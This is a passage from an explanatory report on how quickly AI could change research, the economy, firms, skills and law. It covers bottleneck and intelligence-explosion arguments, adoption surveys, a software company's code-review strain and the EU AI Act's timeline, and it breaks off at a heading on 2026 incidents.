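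Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its harms sooner, because a useful product needs every step to work, while an attacker may need to break only one. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might add little to national income and still let someone disable the financial system. Slow economic growth would therefore not prove that people have plenty of time to prepare.

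### Steps that take physical time

Some weak links exist because nobody has automated them yet, while others are limited by how fast bodies, materials or machines can change. The durations below are rough figures for recent projects.

| Step | Typical duration | Why more thought doesn't simply remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Large machine-learning experiment | days to months | The chips have to complete the calculation |
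| Making an advanced computer chip | about three months | Each wafer goes through hundreds of steps in order |
| Building a chip plant | two to four years | Builders need a very clean building and specialised machines |
| Building a nuclear power station | six to ten years | Construction and safety checks depend on one another |
| Testing a new drug in people | six to eight years | Effects take time to appear, and rare ones need many patients |

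Testing a product can take far longer than designing it, as it did with Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. In January 2020 Moderna and American government scientists settled on a design about two days after researchers published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later. An AI that designed it instantly would have saved about two days. Manufacturers and governments saved years by overlapping the stages of testing and producing doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Faster thinking might have helped most in the decades of earlier research they relied on.

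Running more clinical trials at once does not make each one faster. A company can test ten drugs at the same time, but finding out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years still takes five years. The company can avoid the wait only if something it can measure sooner, such as a change in the blood, reliably predicts the later result. AI might find such a measure, but researchers would probably need some long trials to check it.

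Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, considered these limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests thinking about the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. He lists five things that can limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals grow no faster because a scientist is clever.
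- Some questions need data that nobody has collected.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very capable mind could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change get in the way.
- Physical laws forbid some things altogether.

Amodei thinks these limits will matter most at first, and that intelligence will increasingly find ways around all but the last. A faster experimental method can replace a slow one, and a more effective drug needs a smaller trial because its effect is easier to see. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if the steps that don't get faster took up no more than a tenth of the original time. His forecast therefore requires much shorter experiments and trials as well as faster scientists.

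### Sandberg's limits on self-improvement

The same question arises for AI that improves itself. The futurist Anders Sandberg listed seven things that might limit how fast it improves: economic growth, investment, gathering information through experiments, the complexity of software, the supply of hardware, bandwidth, and the time signals take to travel at the speed of light. Loosemore and Goertzel (2011) respond to each in turn in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They assume that someone has already built an AI able to do the work of an AI researcher, and ask whether anything would stop it from becoming 100 to 1,000 times as capable.

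They expect economic growth and investment to matter little, because companies and rival governments would pour money into a working prototype. If the software proved too complex to improve, the AI could still run on faster hardware. Bandwidth between machines would rarely slow work that could be divided among them. The speed of light would also leave room for machines to run much faster than brains, because nerve signals travel far more slowly than light.

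Loosemore and Goertzel take two of Sandberg's limits more seriously. If the first such AI needed a supercomputer, its owners might be able to build hundreds of copies but not a million, so the explosion would start slowly. The need for experiments is harder to assess in advance. They acknowledge that some experiments may be impossible to speed up, but point out that research companies complain about the shortage of good scientists, not the slowness of nature. They argue that it would be a strange coincidence if science had reached the limits of its talent supply and of experimental speed at the same time.

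This argument shows that more scientists would speed up research today, but not that the gain would continue up to a thousandfold. In the formula Y = 2AH/(A + H), adding either A or H helps when the two are equal, so someone who wanted more output might reasonably complain about a shortage of A. But if A grew tenfold while H stayed the same, almost all further gains would have to come from H. Similarly, companies complain about whatever is scarce now, and if scientific thought became nearly free, they would probably start complaining about a shortage of experiments.

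Loosemore and Goertzel also count a rise from human-level intelligence to 1,000 times that as an explosion, even if it takes a century. They think the first doubling could take two months or five years, so even if they are right that no limit would stop the process, it might or might not outpace people.

### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the most detailed argument that more thinking could overcome the bottlenecks. They estimate that developers increase the computing power available to run AI about 2.5-fold each year, and that each unit of computing power does about ten times as much work as the year before. Together, these estimates imply that AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%.

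They describe this as more than 500 times as fast as human effort, because growth of 2,400% a year is 600 times growth of 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since at these rates human research effort doubles in just under 18 years and AI research effort in about two and a half months.

At first the growth hardly matters, because AI does little of the world's research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI's contribution to match that of all human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. After that, AI's growth rate would largely determine how fast total research effort grows. In their model, which accounts for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce as much progress as a century at the recent pace. Even in their conservative scenario, in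 which the largest training runs stop growing and AI doesn't speed up its own development, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

Critics object that MacAskill and Moorhouse credit AI with every gain in computing power and efficiency but count human researchers only by number, although people also get better tools each year. The separate growth rates may also depend on each other, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. Many technologies improve very fast at first and then slow down, as happened with the cost of reading a genome. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold for the recent yearly growth in the computing power of the largest training runs. Over ten years, the lower figure would give 58-fold growth, and their central figure of 4.5-fold would give more than three-million-fold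 growth.

Defenders can reply that training compute has already grown by many orders of magnitude, so there is no particular reason to expect that growth to stop now. The conservative scenario also leaves a lot of room for error. If research effort grew only twofold a year instead of fivefold, it would still grow about 1,000-fold in a decade, more than the 600-fold the model requires. Critics have a stronger case when they doubt that AI will match human researchers across all fields, because MacAskill and Moorhouse's evidence that it will comes largely from benchmarks.

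The growth figures would matter less if the need for experiments slowed progress in every field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* responds that overall progress is an average over many fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics stalled. It adds that AI researchers could reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. When experiments became the scarce input, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on designing the best ones, and companies would build more laboratories. Robots could later do the physical work.

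The point about averages is weaker for technologies that draw on several fields. A new battery needs chemistry, a factory and a supply of materials, and a breakthrough in mathematics can't replace any of them. Replacing manual labor may also take time, since robots still fail at most household tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the first stage of an industrial expansion to be gradual because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

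They allow for physical limits by supposing that a century of progress would need 10,000 times as much research effort instead of 1,000 times. The research effort in their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of 1,000. But a tenfold allowance makes sense only if enough thought can make up for missing experiments. If research output is Y = 2AH/(A + H), where A is thought and H is what researchers learn from experiments, then unlimited thought with H fixed would only double output. A decade would then produce about 20 years' worth of progress, leaving aside the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A century of progress in a decade would require H to grow at least fivefold. It is much easier to investigate whether researchers could learn five times as much from experiments each year, by designing them better and running more of them, than whether thought in general can replace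 experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that human decisions would not speed up as much as technology. They calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours if everything had happened ten times as fast. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. People are a bottleneck in this example too, but they slow only the response to the missiles, not their arrival.

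### Disagreements about facts and about replaceability

More evidence could fairly directly settle some of these disputes, such as those over how fast computing power is growing, how much research AI already does, how many tasks machines have taken over since 1950, and how long drug trials last. These are questions of fact, though the present estimates are poor. For example, Jones and Tonetti could replace ChatGPT's answers with better records, which might change their conclusions substantially.

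The deeper dispute is about how far machines can replace steps that now depend on people and experiments. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about the pace of AI progress. Better measurements of AI itself would therefore leave much of this disagreement unresolved.

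How easily machines can replace workers is also partly an empirical question. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between equipment and workers. But such estimates come from a period when machines could do only some human tasks, and a machine that could do all of them would be a different kind of input. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but a machine can fully replace a person in any task it has learned. A low elasticity between tasks therefore puts a lasting limit on growth only if machines remain unable to do some tasks.

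Some tasks may remain human work because people want a person to do them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that may not be automated for decades include running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and comforting a confused patient with dementia at night. A parent can refuse to leave a child with a robot without misjudging its abilities, so better AI may not change her mind. But few people care whether a person or a machine designs a chip or tests an alloy, so these preferences would slow research that improves AI much less than the parts of the economy that deal with people.

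## What happens when people and firms adopt AI

American factories had good electric motors for decades before the motors did much for productivity. The economist Paul David used this history in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by then. People who expect AI to change the economy slowly often cite the paper.

### Electric motors and the J-curve

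In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. The machines had to stand close to the shaft, often on several floors, and the whole shaft turned even when only one machine was in use. The first owners to switch to electricity usually replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the shafts. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Owners could then build single-storey factories, place the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the others.

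Central power stations opened in the early 1880s. By David's figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for factory machinery in 1899 and about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Old factories still made money, so their owners had little reason to tear them down. Growing industries switched first because they were building new plants anyway.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson describe the same delay as a *productivity J-curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and for two years ten of them redesign how the firm works. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because the accounts don't count new procedures as a product. In the third year all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units, so measured productivity rises by 28%, though part of that rise is a return on the earlier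 work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimate that measured American productivity in 2017 would have been about 16% higher if it had counted such hidden investment in computers and software.

We would expect weak early productivity figures whether AI follows the J-curve or just isn't much use, so they can't show which is true. It helps more to look at whether firms that reorganise do better than those that don't.

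### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that the speed of diffusion determines how quickly AI changes society. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish four stages: researchers invent new AI methods, companies build products with them, individuals decide to use those products, and firms and professions reorganise around them. Methods can improve very quickly while reorganisation still takes decades.

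"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the limits on how fast AI can be adopted are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Its examples include a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Finding such failures takes real use, which can't be rushed much without putting patients at risk. The paper also questions headline figures on adoption. In one survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

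Critics reply that firms need to rebuild less for AI than they did for electric motors. People can use AI over their existing internet connections and give it instructions in ordinary language. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project point to professionals who started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. A sufficiently capable agent could also take over an existing job as it is, or do the redesign itself. New firms built around AI might also replace old ones that are slow to change, as new factories replaced old ones during electrification.

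The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind. In a joint statement in November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the AI Futures Project agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. The history of factories is good evidence about tools that people have to fit into their work, but weaker evidence about a system that could fit itself into that work.

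### Access, use and effect

Access to AI has spread very fast. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2025, 800 million in October 2025 and about 900 million by February 2026. But someone who asks for one recipe a week counts as a user, so these figures measure how many people use ChatGPT, not how much they rely on it.

The best record of AI use by American firms is a survey the Census Bureau sends out every two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, so the older figures aren't comparable. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* cites Census data showing that 17.3% of businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. If the share keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it will reach half by late 2029.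 If it follows the S-shaped curve common to new technologies, it will reach half around the end of 2028.

AI seems to be spreading faster than electric motors, which took about twenty years to go from under 5% to half of factory power, but the two are measured very differently. David's figures measure the share of power that motors supplied, while the Census Bureau counts a business as using AI if it did so even once in two weeks.

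Other surveys give far higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares several of them. Two more are reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which covers executives surveyed through central banks and a university, and *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

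| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, autumn 2026 | US businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Allen, November 2025 | US individuals | Generative AI for work | about 41% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, winter 2025–26 | Executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | The firm currently uses AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | Staff at all levels | Regular use in at least one function | 89% |

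Much of the difference comes from how firms are weighted. Most businesses are tiny, and the Census figures count every firm equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by their number of employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

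Firms have so far been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI, whereas the progress of the models has repeatedly surprised experts. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption by the end of June was in line with this.

The effects of AI on firms lag well behind its use. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than 90% reported that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. The executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected employment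 at their firms to rise by 0.5%.

Tinkoff and colleagues also found a gap between individuals' and firms' reported gains from AI. Of their 1,719 respondents, 80% said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed at all to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as a year earlier, although AI use had grown. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, for example, the share expanding their use of AI agents beyond pilot projects rose from 27% to 40%.

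People's reports about their own productivity are unreliable. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had sped them up by about 20%. They used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but their misjudgment is still a reason to discount the 80%.

The small group of firms with large profits from AI were more likely to have redesigned their work around it, as the J-curve predicts. This is only a correlation, and McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns. Managers also expect change sooner than it happens. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, about twice the share who later reported that it had.

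### A company that doubled its output of code

AI has spread furthest in programming, so programming gives the earliest view of what happens after adoption. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. He measured productivity by the number of merged pull requests per engineer, which is easy to count. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer submits for others to check before it joins the main code.

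*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among other developers whose use had not changed. Simply comparing users with non-users could mislead, because people who take up AI early may be unusually productive to begin with.

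Average output rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, but reached that level only in the tenth month. Little changed when the target was announced. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with practice. After allowing for company-wide changes in each month, He and colleagues attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Their average estimates for the effect of adoption range from about 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The extra pull requests were larger than before, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting their work to hit the target.

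Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code projects started since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could have been chance. Newer projects seem to have gained more from AI, much as new factories gained more from electrification, but the newer projects also used more modern programming languages.

Checking the work was the harder adjustment. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table converts these percentages into counts, starting from 100 pull requests before the mandate.

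| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and left a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | about 50 | about 155 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more code than before, but the amount nobody looked at grew ninefold. The records can't show whether someone who approved code without commenting read it carefully or didn't read it at all.

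Code quality did not visibly collapse. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written work with a repair than with a new feature. These are coarse measures that would not detect code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so most firms should expect less benefit.

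Reviewers elsewhere are also turning to AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, and 13% to 23% let it write review comments on its own. Interviews suggest that the growing volume of code pushed them to use it. At the company, human review limited output only while managers required a person to do it.

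### From lines of code to software that people use

Merged code is not yet a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through every stage up to release. They combined public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which tool. Many people who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. They also required the pair to have similar activity over the preceding twelve weeks, because people often pick up a new tool just as they get busy.

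The first generation of tools completes the line a programmer is typing, the second is an agent that works alongside her, and the third is an agent that does a task independently and returns the result. The table shows a developer's activity after adopting all three, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Stage | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
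| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits led to a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links, because people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in a product and launch it. Their figures imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

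They then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. Either the extra apps are poor or people can't find and try them any faster than before, and the data don't show which.

Demirer and colleagues compared developers with others from a year earlier, so other changes during that year could have affected the result. To check for this, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI and found their results held up. Some releases may also be yet to come, since the most autonomous agents are recent and large programs take time. And companies increasingly write software for their own use, which never appears in a marketplace. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said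 their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with coding agents. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) documents a similar rise in public coding activity but cautions that it doesn't establish how much more usable software exists. The 30% is best read as the effect on public releases so far, and the full effect could be larger.

### Learning from machines that play better

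Adoption would be easier if AI also helped people learn faster. The clearest test comes from Go, where professionals suddenly had a stronger player to learn from. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to evaluate 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They estimated how much each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have chosen.

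The quality of professional Go play had changed little for decades, but it improved markedly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position. The improvement remained when researchers looked at moves that departed from AI play, so players weren't only memorising the machine's openings. In a separate study of about 750,000 moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that the gains were concentrated early in the game and that younger players improved more. Professionals with thousands of hours of practice thus changed their habits within a few years, though the machines remained far stronger.

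Go players mostly had to work out for themselves why a program's move was good. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2023) tried to extract such reasons from the chess program AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to concepts, and kept only those that were absent from human games and that a second program could learn. Four top grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles of the same kind. All four did better the second time. The study suggests that experts can learn something from a machine that no human teacher knew, but it had only four participants and no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice with unusual puzzles.

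Chess and Go players have a strong reason to learn because they must play without help, whereas people at work can hand a task to AI and learn nothing. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how AI affects learning among nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey, who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a version that gave hints written with teachers' help, or no AI. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those without AI, but scored 17% lower in an exam that everyone took without AI. Pupils who got hints did far better than the no-AI group in practice and about as well in the exam.

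Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. The AI group didn't finish significantly sooner, and averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant for explanations scored better than those who had it write the code, but participants chose how to use it, so the difference may be because keener learners asked for explanations.

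Other trials found large benefits. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 physics students at Harvard take one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that the teaching staff designed. The students learned about twice as much with the tutor, in somewhat less time. In Nigeria, a World Bank team found that a six-week after-school programme with a chatbot and teachers raised pupils' scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, though the comparison pupils had no extra lessons.

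Results depend mostly on whether the learner still has to do the thinking. This is encouraging, since schools and employers can choose tools that require it. But the trials lasted only a single lesson or a few weeks, and nobody has shown that an AI tutor can halve the time it takes to train an engineer.

People may also lose skills they already have. At four Polish clinics, doctors found growths in 28% of bowel examinations before AI was introduced to help spot them. Once the doctors had got used to the AI, they found growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. If the effect is real, it matters most for people whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

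### Young workers and professionals who try to keep up

Surveys of existing firms can miss people whom no firm hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to track employment by age. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as programming and customer service, fell relative to less exposed ones after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

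To rule out that struggling firms explained the decline, the Stanford economists compared occupations within the same firm and month. They estimated the relative decline at 13% in the first version of the study, 16% in a later version cited by Yotzov and colleagues, and 19% in an August 2026 update. In that update, they also found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

Critics accept that young programmers are having trouble finding work but doubt that AI is the reason. They point instead to technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and to the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022. The decline also seems to have begun before AI tools could do much of a programmer's job. Comparing workers within the same firm rules out shocks that affect all its staff equally, but not shocks that make it stop hiring junior programmers in particular. The Stanford economists reply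 that the pattern remains when they exclude computer jobs and technology firms.

Broader data show much less change. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States was not changing much faster than it had during earlier waves of technology. A study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, cited by Yotzov and colleagues, found almost no effect of chatbots on pay or employment in Denmark up to 2024. National figures would barely show a fall of a fifth in employment among people in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations, because that group is a small part of the workforce, so these findings can all be right. The gap looks real, and its steady growth is hard to attribute to a single shock in 2022, but the data can't yet show how much of it AI caused.

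If firms do respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, they save money now but will later have fewer experienced people to review AI's work. Raising salaries won't make up for several missing years of recruits, because a firm's competitors will be short of the same people.

People who already work with AI have trouble keeping up because it changes so fast. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people interviewed both times. Keeping up with the pace was one of four main difficulties, along with explaining AI to others, deciding who is responsible for its effects and weighing conflicting goals. A manager said that a skill set "becomes antiquated overnight", and an AI policy specialist joked that he had trouble thinking beyond the weekend. More people mentioned difficulty keeping up in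 2023, after ChatGPT's release, than in 2021.

Some of them felt they could follow their own specialty but not several at once. Senior people worried most, since they had to manage work based on methods they had never used, while younger ones were more often excited. Anthis and colleagues recruited people who attended online AI events, who are probably more engaged than most, and held the last interviews three years before publication. The study describes how falling behind feels to people in the field, but it can't establish how many are falling behind or whether the problem has got worse since 2023.

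*AI Fatigue*, an opinion essay by an AI practitioner in Communications of the ACM, reports that researchers posted more than 6,000 papers in AI-related categories to one online archive in December 2024. Someone who read for four hours every day would have finished about 8% of them. Nobody needs to read them all, so the difficulty is in choosing which ones matter.

### Whether slow adoption protects people

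Slow adoption protects people from rapid change if it spreads the same change over more years, or if they use the extra time to prepare. Some evidence suggests that it does spread the change out. Most firms report no effect on jobs so far and plan only modest changes over the next six months, and such plans have been accurate. An employee of a typical firm has also had several years to try out AI before her job depended on it.

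But AI keeps improving while a firm waits. If time horizons double every four to seven months, a firm that starts three years late will start with AI that can do tasks about 35 to 500 times as long. Later tools may be easier to use, and the firm can learn from others' mistakes. But it will have to make in one step the changes that earlier adopters made in several, and it may have to make them quickly because its competitors already have. By contrast, factory owners who kept their steam engines could expect electric motors to be much the same five years later.

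Obstacles to AI adoption can also disappear suddenly. Review by people looked like a firm limit on the software company's output, but within ten months a third of its code was going through without human review. New firms can leave out steps that old ones find hard to remove. Slow adoption by most firms also doesn't protect people from the few places where AI is already spreading fast, such as AI laboratories, or from an attacker who uses it against a company that never adopted it.

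Few firms seem to be preparing during the time that slow adoption gives them. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of the bank's small-business training programme. Of these owners, who are not typical, 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024. Only 18% of the users had fully built it into their main operations, and 74% had no formal policy on how their staff may use it. Slow adoption has so far mostly been a delay for such firms, but a few years' delay can still be valuable if they use it to train staff, decide which checks people must keep doing, and hire the beginners who will later do the checking.

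## How quickly laws, regulators and developers respond

Firms that adopt AI slowly may gain time to prepare, but only public institutions can make rules that bind everyone. Developers also have to respond, sometimes to the behaviour of their own systems.

### The pacing problem

By 2011 legal scholars were calling the mismatch between fast technologies and slow law the "pacing problem". They argued that technologies were developing ever faster while legal oversight was, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures deadlock, regulators have to complete more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts take years. In 2008, for example, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it because they feared it would destroy the Earth. The court refused an emergency order, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years. Because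 of such delays, some technologies operate under outdated rules or none at all.

The claim that law is slowing down is disputed. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined American federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found that agencies could still issue large numbers of them fairly quickly. But even if the pace of lawmaking stays constant, law can fall behind a technology that develops at an accelerating rate.

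New technology doesn't always need new law. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes conduct that needs a new rule from cases where an existing rule is unclear, covers too much or too little, or has lost its purpose. Someone who uses a cloned voice to steal money commits fraud under laws much older than AI. Counting only new AI laws therefore exaggerates how far the law lags behind.

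Bengio and colleagues apply the argument to AI. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. One of their examples is the use of training-compute thresholds to decide which models need extra precautions. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. But developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it use more computing power after training. OpenAI released a preview of o1, which did this, six weeks after the Act came into force. The Act partly allows for such changes by letting the European Commission adjust the threshold without a new law.

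Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

### Seven years of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the best-known attempt at a comprehensive law on AI. The table shows months from when the Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021.

| Date | Step | Months since proposal |
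|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| May 2024 | Member states give final approval | 37 |
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses of AI take effect | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models take effect | 51 |
| July 2026 | An amendment postpones the high-risk duties | 63 |
| December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for uses such as hiring and credit | 79 |
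| August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in products such as medical devices | 87 |

Negotiating the Act took 37 of the 79 months before the first high-risk duties begin. The other 42 months are for preparation, including writing the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. The high-risk duties were originally due to begin in August 2026, but the standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement. According to The National Law Review (2026), the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The postponement took eight months to pass, compared with three years for the Act itself.

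The Act also shows how legislators can adapt a bill already in progress to an unexpected development. The Commission's draft contained no specific duties for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT came out 19 months later, legislators added such duties, which took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. A new bill would probably have taken longer. But the longest time horizon METR measured rose about 60-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the first models that had to comply were far more capable than those legislators had debated.

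### Faster responses

California moved faster. Legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The process took less than a year, or almost two years counting from the introduction of SB 1047, a more demanding bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge in detail how such laws affect risk.

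Regulators can act within days if they already have the power. Four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after making changes. In January 2025 the same authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's service ten days after the release of its R1 model. Voters in New Hampshire received calls imitating President Biden's voice on 21 January 2024. By 8 February the US Federal Communications Commission had ruled that a 1991 law on automated calls covered voices made with AI.

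None of these measures needed new legislation, and each dealt with a specific service or practice. Existing powers help less when nobody has authority over a problem or regulators don't know it exists.

### Evidence that arrives too late

Regulators and schools also need evidence about how AI affects people, which may be out of date by the time they get it. *A Framework for institutional change in the age of AI* (Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein, 2026) compares generative AI with earlier changes in university teaching. New kinds of calculator arrived about ten years apart, which gave teachers time to adjust, and reformers of science teaching usually tested a method before spreading it. But students were using AI tools before anyone knew how to teach with them, and a tool that a lecturer introduces in week 1 may behave quite differently by week 14.

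Perl-Nussbaum and Finkelstein warn that findings about particular AI tools may be obsolete before they are published. If a study takes six months to run and another year to publish, and the developer releases a new version every four months, the tool will have changed four times by the time readers see the results. They don't measure how often this happens, and a new version doesn't necessarily invalidate an old result. For example, Bastani and colleagues found that pupils learn less when a chatbot does their thinking. That finding probably depends less on the chatbot's version than a measurement of its error rate does.

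The paper therefore recommends basing teaching on methods that will outlast any one tool, such as having students check and refine AI's answers, and revising course policies as tools change. The same reasoning applies to law. A duty to test a model and report serious failures can still apply after developers change how they build models, while a fixed compute threshold may become outdated.

### Response times in the 2026 incidents

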